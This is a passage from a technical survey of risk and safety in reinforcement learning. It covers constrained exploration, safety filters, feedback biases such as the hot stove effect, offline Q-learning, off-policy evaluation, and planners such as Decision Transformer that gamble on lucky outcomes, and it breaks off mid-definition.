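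The ORAC method explores with a high estimate of reward and a low estimate of cost, while the policy it trains stays risk-averse. It found the long path. However, it is designed to treat uncertain actions as low-cost while it collects data, so it can be dangerous outside a simulator.

Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, tried to limit this danger. Their method, COX-Q, is also optimistic about reward, and adjusts each exploratory action as follows:

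1. If the predicted cost is within the limit, COX-Q shifts the policy's usual action towards higher reward.
2. If the prediction is over the limit, it looks for a shift that neither raises predicted cost nor lowers predicted reward.
3. It shortens any shift that would take the average predicted cost past the limit.

If the cost limit is 10, the predicted cost is 8, and each unit of shift adds 4, the agent can shift by half a unit. But if the critic underestimated the cost by 2, the true cost was already 10, and the same shift raises it to 12. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes accurate cost estimates. They also use the recent measured cost to adjust how far the agent may explore, and on some tasks they drop the lowest quantiles of the cost critics, the opposite of the truncation in TQC.

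The experiments compared five methods in a driving simulator, in overtaking and at two kinds of junction without traffic lights. The table adds up the results from all three scenarios. A timeout means the car failed to reach its goal within 60 seconds.

| Method | Collisions in 6,000 test runs | Timeouts in testing | Collisions and off-road events in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID Lagrangian, on-policy | 709 | 0 | 14,179 |
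| SAC-Lag | 282 | 2 | 5,290 |
| CAL | 245 | 19 | 3,958 |
| ORAC, with quantile critics | 143 | 985 | 10,641 |
| COX-Q | 132 | 5 | 4,582 |

COX-Q and ORAC had similar numbers of collisions in testing, but ORAC often avoided them by not finishing, including in 887 of the 2,000 overtaking runs. In training, COX-Q had less than half as many unsafe events as ORAC. CAL had fewer still, although it was not the safest method after training. Li and colleagues trained each method only once here, so the smaller differences are unreliable.

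Even COX-Q collided in 2.2% of test runs, or 22 in every 1,000. The cost limit was 0.01 and each collision added a cost of 10, so the limit allowed one collision per 1,000 runs, ignoring discounting.

On navigation tasks with rare costs, restricting exploration made little difference. Early in training, the critics underestimated cost and the agents exceeded the limit. Li and colleagues call the underestimation "the major bottleneck" on such tasks. This evidence is also correlational, but it suggests that careful exploration cannot make up for a critic that hasn't learned where the costs are.

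### Filters that override the agent

An agent can stay within a limit on average cost and still cause catastrophes. If a catastrophe has a cost of 1,000 and the limit is 25, one episode in forty can end in catastrophe. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen et al.) studies a stricter requirement, that the agent never enters a failure state. A safety filter checks every action the agent proposes and replaces any that could lead to an unavoidable failure, even if the agent's own critic rates it highly.

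Oh and colleagues define a perfect filter as one that changes an action only if that action could take the agent out of the largest set of states from which it can always stay safe. They prove that an agent behind such a filter never fails, even during training. They also prove that any learning algorithm that converges on ordinary problems still converges with the filter in place, and that the policy it learns, run through the same filter, earns as much reward as the best policy that never fails.

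Oh and colleagues built two imperfect filters for a simulated car. The rollout filter simulates the proposed action followed by a fallback maneuver, and allows the action if the car ends up safely stopped. This filter allowed no violations on either of two tasks across five random seeds. The other filter uses a learned value function to estimate whether the situation is safe. Errors in that function led to some violations, though fewer than with CPO or an ordinary SAC agent whose episodes ended at the first violation. Both filters matched or exceeded the rewards of these two baselines.

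The learned filter brings back the problem it is meant to solve. Suppose it wrongly approves 1% of dangerous actions, with independent errors. An agent that proposes 100 different dangerous actions then has a 63% chance of getting at least one approved, and if that action earns a high reward, training will make the agent repeat it. The rollout filter avoids this only because it has a simulator that correctly predicts where each action leads.

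A filter also needs a definition of failure states and a fallback that works from wherever the agent is. For the simulated car, stopping is always safe. But a robot that brakes on a wet ramp might slide off the edge, so a filter that relied on braking could let it cross and then fail to save it. Oh and colleagues' proof also assumes that every episode starts in a safe state and that the environment's behavior does not change.

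Filters can also interfere with learning. *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) warns that they can lead to "arbitrarily bad exploration". This warning is compatible with the proof, which concerns a perfect filter and an agent that eventually learns all it needs to. An overly strict filter may block the only route to a better policy, and even a perfect filter does not guarantee fast learning.

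ActSafe, the method in that paper, replaces the known simulator with a learned model that estimates its own uncertainty. It uses the highest expected cost across all versions of the environment that fit the data. It allows a new policy only if that policy is close enough to a known safe one that its cost must stay within the limit. Among the allowed policies, the agent picks those that will give it the most information about the environment, which gradually enlarges the safe set. The safety guarantee holds with high probability and covers expected cost, so the agent can still fail. The guarantee also requires that the environment responds smoothly to changes in action, that the model's uncertainty estimates are accurate, and that the agent starts with at least one safe policy.

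## What feedback corrects, and what happens without it

When an agent takes an action it has overrated, the reward is usually lower than expected, so the estimate falls, and after a few more tries the agent switches to something else. This correction is the best reason to doubt that optimistic estimates keep agents seeking risk for long. An agent that has underrated an action, however, stops taking it and so collects no evidence that would raise the estimate. Over many rounds, feedback removes overestimates but leaves underestimates in place, which can make the agent avoid risk.

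### The hot stove effect

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this asymmetry the hot stove effect. The name recalls Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will not sit on a cold one either. Suppose an option pays +1 or −1 with equal probability, so that it is truly worth 0, and the alternative is a safe 0. The agent tries the option once. Half the time it gets −1 and never tries again, so its estimate stays at −1. Otherwise it gets +1, tries once more and ends with an average of 1 or 0. The final estimate averages

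½ × (−1) + ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 0 = −0.25

The payoffs were fair, but the estimate was too low on average because the agent stopped sampling after bad luck and not after good luck. When the agent continued, feedback still reduced the inflation, lowering the estimate from 1 to an average of 0.5.

Denrell proves in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that the bias remains even if a learner only samples an option less often after poor results, rather than abandoning it, and that most Bayesian learners also end up underestimating the option. According to Denrell and March, slower learning and a less reliable memory weaken the effect because the learner keeps returning to options that gave poor results, though some of those options really are bad.

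The distribution of outcomes can reverse the effect. *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* (2007) shows that when outcomes are symmetric, a risk-neutral learner may come to prefer a sure thing to an equally good gamble, even if it samples optimally. When the gamble has negative skew, with mostly fairly good outcomes and a few very bad ones, the learner can become risk-seeking. Many hazards have this shape, including the earlier option with a one-in-100 chance of losing 1,000. An agent has no reason to stop choosing that option before its first loss, so feedback corrects the overestimate only after the agent has lost 1,000.

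### Why epsilon-greedy learning prefers the steady option

Epsilon-greedy is one of the simplest learning rules. At each step the agent takes the action with the highest average reward so far, except that with probability ε it picks an action at random. The rule makes no reference to variance. Haupt and Narayanan (2022), in *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, nevertheless prove that when a fixed payoff and a variable one are equally good on average, the agent's probability of choosing the fixed one approaches 1. The theorem has three conditions:

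- The exploration rate ε shrinks towards zero, but slowly enough that exploration never stops for good. A rate of 1/t at step t qualifies, and 1/t² does not.
- An action with a fixed payoff is at least as good on average as every other action.
- The rewards of the other actions are continuous and symmetric around their averages. (The result also holds for a reward of +1 or −1.)

In simulations, the agent was also risk-averse when rewards were skewed like an exponential distribution. When even the steadiest action's reward varied a little, the agent still favored that action, but no longer exclusively.

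The proof uses the running total of rewards from the risky action. The safe action is worth 0. While the total is above zero, the risky action has the higher average, so the agent takes it at almost every step and the total changes quickly. When the total is below zero, the agent takes the risky action only when it explores, so the total hardly changes. Because a random walk spends most of its time where it moves least, the total is below zero most of the time.

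If ε stays at 0.02, for instance, the agent takes the risky action on 99% of steps when the total is positive and on 1% when it is negative. The total is then above zero only about 9% of the time in the long run, according to a standard formula for such walks. That share falls towards zero as ε does.

Haupt and Narayanan give two corrections that restore neutrality. One divides each reward by the square root of the probability with which the agent chose the action, so a reward from an action chosen with 1% probability counts ten times as much. The total then moves equally fast on both sides of zero and is positive half the time. The proof covers only two actions, one with a fixed payoff, and requires ε to fall more slowly than 1/√t. In simulations, the correction failed when exploration decreased faster or when there was a third action.

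Dividing by the probability itself, the usual way to remove the bias from such estimates, overcorrects the agent's behavior. In the example, it would make the risky action look better about 91% of the time, and the agent in the simulation did become risk-seeking. The correction that made the agent's behavior neutral left its estimates biased.

The other correction adds an exploration bonus to each action's average reward:

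ρ √( log t / N )

Here N is the number of times the agent has taken the action, and ρ sets the size of the bonus. At step 10,000 with ρ at 2, an action with 100 tries gets a bonus of 0.61 and one with 5,000 tries gets 0.09. The bonus works for any number of equally good actions if ρ is large enough. In the simulations, 2 was large enough and 0.02 was not. But the bonus works by sending the agent back to actions that went badly, even near a hazard.

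Unneeded caution is harmful too. In another simulation, the risky action was better by 0.1 on average, but the agent still favored the safe one for a long time. Haupt and Narayanan give the example of a lender that learns about repayment only from the loans it makes. It may keep rejecting applicants whose credit histories vary more, even if they are just as likely to repay.

### When safe behavior makes danger harder to estimate

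An agent that rarely violates safety constraints has little data on what leads to violations. Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026) call this the safety paradox in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*. As a policy becomes safer, violations become rarer, the estimate of danger becomes less reliable, and the policy may become less safe again. Ordinary rewards don't have this problem, because an agent that gets more reward also gets more data about how to earn it.

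Their measure of the danger in a state x is

F(x) = E[ γ^N ]

where N is the number of steps until the first violation. With γ at 0.97, a certain violation 10 steps ahead gives a danger of 0.74, one 100 steps ahead gives 0.05, and a state that never leads to a violation gives 0. If the agent estimates F from K separate runs, and N has mean μ and standard deviation σ, then Yang and colleagues prove that the average relative error is at most

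|ln γ| σ/√K + (ln γ)² σ²/γ^μ

They also prove that a safer policy has a larger σ, at least in states far from a violation, and a larger σ raises this bound. The proof assumes that at every step even the safer policy is at least as likely to move towards a violation as away from it, so it compares policies that fail sooner with policies that fail later and does not cover a policy that never fails.

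A higher bound on the error doesn't necessarily mean a larger error. To compare the two, suppose a robot is ten steps from a ledge, and each step takes it closer with a fixed probability and otherwise further away. The table gives the bound and the actual standard error for 100 runs, with γ = 0.97.

| Chance that a step goes towards the ledge | Average steps to the fall | Standard deviation | Standard error of the danger estimate | Proven bound |
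|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12.5 | 2.7 | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| 60% | 50 | 35 | 6% | 520% |
| 55% | 100 | 99 | 10% | over 19,000% |

(The paper works through a similar walk but overstates its variance, because it treats the stages of the walk as copies of a single stage when they are independent. The table uses the correct variance, which still rises as the policy gets safer.)

The error grows by a factor of about 13 in this example, but the bound grows about ten thousandfold, so the bound is almost useless for estimating the error's size. Holding the number of runs at 100 also makes the safer robot's error look smaller than it would if each robot recorded the same number of steps. In 10,000 recorded steps, the first robot would fall about 800 times and the last, safest robot about 100 times, so the last would have far fewer complete runs to learn from.

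### A second policy that looks for trouble

Yang and colleagues respond by training a second policy to cause violations. MICE, the method that stores unsafe states, makes more use of the violations an agent has already had, whereas this method produces new ones. It works as follows:

1. The main policy collects data as usual.
2. When the critic judges more than 95% of recent experience to be safe, the second policy takes over half of the data collection. The total amount of data stays the same.
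3. A constraint keeps the two policies similar, so that the second one finds violations close to where the main policy already goes.
4. The algorithm weights each of the second policy's experiences by how likely the main policy would have been to produce it.

The weight in the last step is a product with one factor for each action leading up to the experience. If the main policy was half as likely as the second policy to take each of three actions, the weight is one eighth. Over long sequences the product can shrink to nearly zero, which is another reason to keep the policies similar.

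Yang and colleagues compared their algorithm with eight others on 14 simulated navigation and running tasks. Theirs had the lowest average cost. The same algorithm without the second policy had the highest return, but it was only slightly higher than theirs. The table shows results for these two on six tasks at the end of training, averaged over five seeds.

| Task | Violating steps per episode, main policy only | With second policy | Return, main policy only | With second policy |
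|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, reach a goal | 0.61 | 0.09 | 26.5 | 25.8 |
| Point robot, push a box | 0.78 | 0.44 | 19.1 | 22.7 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2,809 | 2,832 |
| Walker | 0.01 | 0.00 | 2,787 | 2,620 |
| Humanoid | 0.09 | 0.01 | 5,351 | 5,270 |
| Hopper | 2.23 | 0.33 | 2,948 | 3,119 |

The differences on the pushing task and on Hopper could be luck, because results varied so much between seeds. The reaching task gives a clearer result, but even there the better agent spent one step in violation about every eleven episodes.

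Yang and colleagues also measured the intermediate steps. Without the second policy, violations made up less than 1% of the stored data on nearly every task. Adding it raised their share about tenfold on most tasks. In the four tasks where they measured the error in the danger estimate, the errors clustered much more tightly around zero with the second policy. Like the MICE results, this evidence comes from an intervention, so it is stronger than a correlation. But the second policy also exposes the agent to more varied situations, which may help in other ways.

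More violations in the data did not always help. Average cost over eight tasks was lower when the second policy activated more readily, at a threshold of 90% instead of 95% or 98%. But at 50%, cost was higher than at all three, possibly because the data no longer resembled what the main policy would encounter.

On a real ramp, the second policy would deliberately steer the robot off the edge, whereas a violation in a simulator only uses computing time. Yang and colleagues intend their method for agents that finish training in a simulator before deployment, so only the final policy has to be safe. An agent that learns in the real world would need a model in which to simulate accidents, and its danger estimates would be only as accurate as the model's representation of the hazard.

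### Forgetting past catastrophes

An agent can also forget what it has learned about a hazard. Agents such as DQN train on a store of recent experience, and new experience gradually replaces the old. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) points out that once catastrophes drop out of the store, nothing in training discourages the agent from returning to them. Large penalties don't help, because they drop out too. On simple test problems, DQN kept revisiting catastrophic states for as long as it kept learning.

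Keeping all past experience only slows the forgetting. Suppose a robot falls 100 times in its first 100,000 steps and then learns to avoid the ledge. After 10 million steps, one stored step in 100,000 is a fall, so if each update samples 32 steps at random, only about one update in 3,000 includes a fall. The robot can forget because each update to a neural network can change its estimates for every state. An agent with a table of Q-values would not forget in this way, because learning about one state doesn't change the entries for other states.

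Lipton and colleagues add a fear model, a separate network that predicts the probability of a catastrophe within a set number of steps. It trains on equal numbers of states from two permanent stores, one of states that came shortly before a catastrophe and one of safe states. The agent subtracts the prediction F, multiplied by a constant λ, from its usual target:

target = r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

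If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy enters the danger zone with probability at most δ, a correct fear model lowers the average reward by at most λδ, or 0.01 when λ is 10 and δ is 0.1%. This guarantee is of little use when the best route runs close to the hazard, because δ is then large. The warning must also come early enough. When the model predicted only a few steps ahead, it flagged only states where the catastrophe was already unavoidable, and it seemed not to help.

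Agents with the fear model avoided catastrophe indefinitely on the simple problems. In the Atari game *Asteroids*, where every lost life counted as a catastrophe, they had fewer catastrophes and scored higher than agents without it.

*Trial without Error* (2017) found similar forgetting after human supervision. A person at first blocked every catastrophic action. When the blocking stopped and the agent received only penalties, it learned to avoid most catastrophes, but their rate leveled off above zero. In *Pong*, an agent still under blocking attempted a catastrophic action about once every hundred episodes. Removing the randomness from its choices did not lower the rate, but turning off learning did, which suggests that continued training caused the lapses.

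### Learning from fixed records

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of records, such as a website's log of what it recommended and what people bought. The agent never tries an action, so it never gets the disappointing reward that would correct an overestimate. One of the conditions for an unsafe choice, that the agent commits before getting feedback, therefore holds throughout training.

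Estimates are least reliable for the actions that appear least often in the records, and taking the maximum favors these actions. An agent that could act would try the action that looks best and get a better estimate, but an offline agent can only reuse the same few records. For an action with no records, the network can only guess by extrapolating, and bootstrapping spreads that guess to the estimates for other states.

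Kumar, Zhou and colleagues proposed Conservative Q-Learning, or CQL, in 2020. It adds a penalty to the ordinary squared error:

loss = α E[ log Σ exp Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a) ] + ½ E[ (Q(s, a) − target)² ]

The state s and action a come from the records, the sum runs over all available actions a′, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm of the sum is a smooth stand-in for the maximum. Minimizing the loss therefore pushes down the actions with the highest estimates and pushes up the recorded ones. For a table of Q-values and fixed targets, the minimum is at

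Q(s, a) = target − α (q/p − 1)

where p is the action's share of the records in that state and q is its share of the sum of exponentials. Suppose 99% of the records in a state show a robot taking the corridor, with a target of 5, and 1% show it taking a path along a ledge, with a target of 6. With α at 1, the corridor's estimate becomes 5.04 and the ledge's falls to 2.08, so the robot takes the corridor. If each route made up half the records, the estimates would be 5.25 and 5.75, and it would take the ledge.

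This is the right choice if the 6 came from a few lucky crossings, but if the ledge path really is worth 6, the robot gives up 1 every time. The formula gives the same penalty in both cases because it depends on the action's share of the records, not on how many records there are. With α fixed, a hundred thousand crossings out of ten million records would bring the same penalty as ten out of a thousand. CQL also offers little protection when the people who produced the records often took the dangerous route.

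Kostrikov, Nair and Levine took another approach in 2021 with Implicit Q-Learning, or IQL, which avoids estimating the value of unrecorded actions during training. It learns a value V for each state as well as a Q-value for each recorded action, using two losses:

loss for V = E[ |τ − 1(u < 0)| u² ], where u = Q(s, a) − V(s)

loss for Q = E[ ( r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a) )² ]

The term 1(u < 0) equals 1 when u is negative and 0 otherwise. With τ at 0.9, the first loss penalizes a V that is too low nine times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount. If three equally common actions have Q-values of 2, 4 and 9, V is 7.9 instead of their average, 5. As τ approaches 1, V approaches 9, the Q-value of the best recorded action. The policy then imitates the recorded actions, giving more weight to those whose Q-value exceeds V.

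The second loss averages over what followed each action, so a single lucky outcome can't set the value of an action with many records. But IQL still pulls V towards the highest Q-values among the recorded actions. If the 9 came from a handful of lucky records, V will be too high, and bootstrapping will pass the error to earlier states. Restricting the agent to recorded actions removes the most extreme extrapolations, but the optimizer's curse still affects the choice among those actions.

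Pessimism can change an agent's route as well as its estimates. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) penalizes randomness in one-step returns and tests this on a navigation task where the straight line to the target crosses a danger zone. Agents with a stronger penalty tended to go around the zone, though the demonstration used only one run per setting. The straight line was the better route for a risk-neutral agent, so the detour gave up average reward for safety rather than correcting a mistake.

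### Grading a policy with the model that chose it

Without new feedback, designers also have to judge a finished policy from existing records. A common method is to train a model to predict outcomes, choose the policy with the best predicted outcome, and report that prediction as the expected gain. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) found 55 papers from ten years of the journal *Management Science* that reported gains from a policy optimized on data. Of these, 53 relied on a model's predictions to evaluate the policy, and 35 used the same model that had chosen it. Sixteen of the 53 concerned healthcare.

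To measure the possible error, Bastani and colleagues simulated assigning refugees to 43 American locations, modeled on a real program that aims to raise employment. A refugee's chance of finding work was half a personal effect and half a location effect. The location effect was the same for everyone and every place was full, so no assignment could raise the expected number of people in work. The standard method still estimated gains of around 60%. Published estimates for real refugee matching range from 22% to 75%.

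Selecting with one set of estimates and valuing with another does not fix this, because that works only if the second set's errors average out to zero. Bastani and colleagues give an example where they don't, which is easy to adapt to a robot. Suppose the benefit of driving faster rises steadily to 10 at 99% of full speed, then drops to 0 at full speed because the robot leaves the ramp. A designer with unlimited, noise-free data fits a straight line through zero. The line is typically off by only 0.58, but at full speed it predicts 9.95 instead of 0, and the optimizer picks full speed. A second model fitted to fresh data would be the same line, so it would overestimate full speed by the same amount. Regularization, which pulls poorly supported estimates towards a default, can cause the same problem even when the form of the model is correct, because it pulls both models the same way.

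A safer method, inverse probability weighting, uses only real outcomes. It takes the cases where the recorded decision matches what the new policy would have done and divides each outcome by the probability of that decision. A refugee placed where only 2% of refugees went therefore counts as 50 people. The estimate is unbiased if the probabilities are known and the test data was not used to choose the policy. In the simulation, though, it was too noisy to be useful.

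Refugee matching may still work despite these problems. After Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism, Bansak, Paulson and colleagues re-evaluated matching for the United States using weighted outcomes, including a version that uses a model's predictions to reduce noise (*Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*, 2026). The gains were similar in size under every method and statistically significant in most cases.

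### Tuning on the same records

The optimizer's curse also affects designers who use unbiased estimates to choose among many policies. Saito and Nomura (2024), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Can Even be Harmful in Off-Policy Learning*, tested this by tuning hyperparameters, the settings that determine how a policy learns. They trained policies on 1,000 simulated records and scored them on another 1,000 with inverse probability weighting. An automatic search tried 1,000 settings and kept the one with the highest score. Because the search compared so many settings on the second set of records, those records could no longer serve as an independent test of the chosen policy.

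When the policy that produced the records chose at random, tuning found a much better one. But when that policy was already close to optimal, tuning started from it and ended with a significantly worse one, even though the new policy's score was substantially higher. In this case, random search reached lower scores than adaptive search but found better policies, because adaptive search was more likely to find settings with badly inflated scores.

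Saito and Nomura propose two corrections. The pessimistic one replaces each policy's score with the lower end of a confidence interval. The other mixes each new policy with the original:

mixed policy = (1 − w) × new policy + w × original policy

The weight w rises when the original policy significantly outperforms the candidates, and falls when it does worse. When the original policy was near-optimal, using both corrections kept the final policy from performing much worse than the original. Adding the pessimistic score improved the final policy by 1.6%, and adding the mixing improved it by 23.6%. So most of the benefit came from staying close to behavior that the records supported, rather than from lowering the scores.

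When the original policy was random, mixing slowed the search because the algorithm needed time to establish that the original was not worth imitating. These experiments measured average reward, so they don't show whether either correction avoids rare disasters. A policy that stays close to the original will also repeat any dangerous actions in the records, as long as the original's average reward makes it look worth copying.

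## Planners that count on good luck

An agent with a fixed set of records can also use them to learn a model of its environment, often called a world model, and then plan with it. Planning of this kind has four steps:

1. The planner proposes many sequences of actions.
2. The model predicts what would follow each sequence.
3. The planner scores each prediction, for example by its total reward or by how close it ends to a goal.
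4. The agent carries out some or all of the best-scoring sequence, then plans again.

Many planners repeat the first three steps before the agent acts. The cross-entropy method, for example, draws sequences at random, keeps the best-scoring ones, draws new sequences that resemble them, and so on.

The chosen sequence can do worse than the planner predicted for two reasons. The first is model exploitation, where the model is wrong about some sequences and the search finds the ones it overrates. The second is that the planner treats a lucky outcome as something it can choose, even though the model is right about everything that could happen. More data would reduce the first error but not the second.

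### Choosing the outcome along with the action

*Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Villaflor, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two actions. Action 1 leads to a reward of +10 or −10 with equal probability, for an average of 0. Action 2 leads to 6 or 4, for an average of 5, so both its average and its worst outcome are better.

Suppose a model has learned all four outcomes and their probabilities perfectly. A planner that searches for the predicted trajectory with the highest return finds the one worth 10 and takes action 1. The inflation is 10, even though every prediction was correct. Trajectory Transformer can make this mistake because it predicts states, actions and rewards as a single sequence, much as a language model predicts words. When it searches for the best sequence, it chooses the environment's response along with its own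 action.

The exponential score that Eriksson and Dimitrakakis used for uncertainty about the environment gives a softer version of the same preference when R is the random return of an action:

score = (1/β) log E[ exp(βR) ]

At β = 1, action 1 scores about 9.3 and action 2 about 5.4. As before, a positive β rewards variance, which is 100 for action 1 and 1 for action 2. Action 1 scores higher once β exceeds about 0.12. As β grows, the score approaches the highest possible return, which the trajectory search maximizes.

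The same score can be written in a way that shows where the optimism comes from:

score = max over q of { E_q[R] − KL(q, p)/β }

Here p is the true set of probabilities, q is any other set, and KL measures how far q is from p. An agent that maximizes this score behaves as if it could choose the odds but received a penalty for changing them. For action 1 at β = 1, moving nearly all the probability to the +10 incurs a penalty of log 2, or 0.69, which leaves 9.31.

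Designers can end up using this score unintentionally. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) describes a popular approach in which designers assume the agent behaved optimally and infer which actions it took. In a random environment, this assumption also makes lucky transitions look more likely than they are, and the value estimates follow the formula above. Levine warns that the agent may then take extremely risky actions as long as they have some chance of a high reward. The remedy is to hold the environment's probabilities at their true values and optimize only the policy.

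### Asking for a high return

A return-conditioned policy makes a similar mistake without any search. Decision Transformer, the best-known example, learns from records to predict which action an agent took, given the state and the return that followed. After training, the designer enters the return they want and the agent takes the predicted action. By Bayes' rule, with z as the requested return, the policy is

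P(a | s, R = z) ∝ P(a | s) × P(R = z | s, a)

If the designer asks for 10 in the two-action example, the agent always takes action 1, because only that action has any chance of producing 10. The formula leaves out what happens when the gamble fails.

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows that unlimited data does not help. In its gambling task, one action always gives 1, and another gives 1 half the time but averages −2.5. If both actions appear equally often in the data, a third of the trajectories that earned 1 came from the gamble. An agent asked for a return of 1 therefore gambles a third of the time and averages −0.17, although the safe action would always have given it 1.

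They also prove that an agent can reliably achieve a requested goal only if learning that a trajectory reached it would not change the probabilities of what happened in the environment along the way. A return of 10 fails this test because it shows that the coin landed well. Their method, ESPER, sorts trajectories into groups that carry as little information as possible about luck, then labels each trajectory with its group's average return. In the two-action example, every use of action 1 would ideally be labeled 0 and every use of action 2 labeled 5, so a request for 5 gives action 2.

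The table shows each method's best result on three random tasks, where the highest possible average is 1.

| Task | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-Learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| *2048* | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Conservative Q-Learning solves the gambling task because it averages over outcomes. But it did worse than Decision Transformer at Connect Four, so averaging alone is not enough for a method to do well at a harder task. *Dichotomy of Control* (2022) objects that grouping trajectories only defers the problem, since the groups may still contain information about luck, which the policy cannot reproduce.

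Conditioning on success does not always lead to gambling. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) traces the failures to a mismatch between the definition of success and the objective. Suppose the objective is to reach a goal, and two equally common actions reach it 90% and 45% of the time. Conditioning on success raises the first action's share to two thirds and the overall success rate from 67.5% to 75%. This improvement is cautious, since always taking the first action would give 90%. The mismatch arises when success is defined as a return of 10 but the designer cares about the average return.

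### Planning for the worst predicted future

Villaflor and colleagues' remedy is to model the agent's behavior and the environment's responses separately. Their method, SPLT Transformer, learns up to 16 ways the agent might behave, such as following closely or hanging back, and up to 16 ways the world might respond. The planner predicts the return R_ij of every behavior i under every response j, at most 256 combinations, and picks the behavior that attains

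max over i of { min over j of R_ij }

The planner carries out the first action and then repeats the calculation. This is called max-min planning. In the two-action example, the worst cases are −10 and 4, so the planner takes action 2.

Villaflor and colleagues first tested it on a simple driving task in which the agent's car follows another along a straight road. Half the time the lead car brakes hard at the last possible moment, and otherwise it speeds away. The agent cannot tell beforehand which will happen. It earns reward for distance and loses 100 for a crash. The records came from controllers of varying aggressiveness, some of which crashed. Each method had 100 trials with each of three random seeds.

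| Method | Average return | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Max-min planning | 78.5 | 100% |
| Decision Transformer, asked for the maximum return | 28.5 | 50% |
| Decision Transformer, asked for the best controller's average | 68.9 | 100% |
| Decision Transformer, hand-tuned request | 73.4 | 100% |
| Trajectory Transformer, default search | 58.8 | 100% |
| Trajectory Transformer, more aggressive search | 67.3 | 92% |
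| Imitation of the records | 58.0 | 100% |

When the designer set the target return to the maximum, Decision Transformer crashed every time the lead car braked. Only the target changed between its three rows of results, so this is strong evidence that the high target caused the crashes. A more aggressive search had a similar, smaller effect on Trajectory Transformer. Its average return rose, but it sometimes crashed because the search had selected a prediction in which both cars kept going at full speed.

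The next two tests, NoCrash and Leaderboard, used the CARLA driving simulator. In NoCrash, the agents learned from about 300,000 steps of dense traffic in one town and then drove 25 routes in another. Leaderboard has harder maneuvers, such as changing lanes on a highway. One of the methods, Implicit Q-Learning, averages over what followed each recorded action, so it is not misled by a single lucky trajectory.

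| Method | NoCrash success rate | Leaderboard collisions per km | Leaderboard route completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min planning | 96.3% | 1.9 | 94.6% |
| Decision Transformer, maximum return | 92.0% | 1.7 | 96.2% |
| Decision Transformer, tuned request | 96.0% | 1.5 | 97.5% |
| Trajectory Transformer | 89.0% | 3.2 | 66.2% |
| Imitation | 95.3% | 4.6 | 95.3% |
| Implicit Q-Learning | 99.0% | 2.1 | 100.0% |

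The NoCrash results roughly fit the explanation, since the two methods most prone to assuming good luck did worse than plain imitation. But max-min planning beat imitation by only one point, and Decision Transformer's score of 92% varied by about 7 points between seeds. Implicit Q-Learning, which doesn't plan for the worst case, did best and drove the fastest.

This pattern did not appear on Leaderboard. Decision Transformer had slightly fewer collisions when conditioned on the maximum return than max-min planning did, and imitation had the most. This is possibly because the records came from a single autopilot, so a high return may have reflected good driving more than luck. With only three seeds and such large variation, the collision rates can't establish whether that is the reason. Counting on luck can cause crashes, as the braking task shows, but the Leaderboard results suggest that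 it was not the main cause there.

Max-min planning can sacrifice average reward because it ignores how likely each future is. Suppose one route gives 10 on 99% of trips and 3 on the rest, and another always gives 4. The planner takes the second because its worst case is better by 1, but this loses almost 6 per trip on average. Max-min is the extreme case of the CVaR criterion, where α, the fraction of worst outcomes considered, shrinks to zero.

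Noise in the predictions makes max-min planning even more cautious. If all 256 combinations had the same true value and the prediction errors were independent and normally distributed, the lowest estimate among a behavior's 16 futures would be 1.77 standard deviations too low on average. Picking the best of 16 behaviors would offset only about half of that error. Max-min planning also doesn't protect against a disaster that is missing from the model, and with 16 possible responses, a one-in-100 event could easily be missing.

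### An opponent the model cannot see

Chess is deterministic, but it looks random to a player whose model leaves out the opponent's moves. *Vector Quantized Models for Planning* (2021) used this to test MuZero, a planning system that learns its own model and searches a tree of future moves. The two-player version plans over both sides' moves, while the single-player version plans over only its own and treats the opponent as part of the environment. Against the chess program Stockfish, the single-player version did considerably worse, and giving it more simulations per move lowered its performance further.

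Suppose, for example, that a model is trained on records of drivers who go on green and stop on red, and it learns to predict outcomes from the starting state and the actions alone. In the records, going always led to a safe crossing, because drivers went only on green. The model therefore predicts a safe crossing whenever a planner chooses to go. Similarly, chess players capture a queen when the opponent has left it undefended, so a model given only one side's moves learns to predict good outcomes from capturing queens.

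*Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) formalizes the problem and explains why MuZero did surprisingly well in some random environments. The value of the first action is correct because it averages over everything that might follow, so the search is less likely to explore bad first moves. Values become misleading from the second action onwards, which is consistent with the finding that more search led to worse play in chess.

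*Vector Quantized Models for Planning* addresses this problem by giving the search tree separate branches for what the environment might do. In chess, the agent played as well as two-player MuZero when the search assumed the worst reply at those branches. It played less well when the search weighted replies by their predicted probability, and extra search did not seem to help. The model had learned from human games at many levels, so it predicted weaker replies than those of its opponent, Stockfish. Assuming the worst is accurate in chess, where the opponent is trying to win, but less so in driving, because other drivers are mostly not trying to cause a crash.

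A later system, Stochastic MuZero, also represents chance outcomes separately in its model. According to *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model*, it matched or exceeded the best results in *2048* and backgammon without getting worse at Go.

### When the model is wrong in the planner's favor

All the failures so far could occur with a perfect knowledge of the odds. Model exploitation requires an error in the model. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines it by comparing two policies, π and π′. If J is a policy's true average return and Ĵ is the return the model predicts, the model is exploitable when

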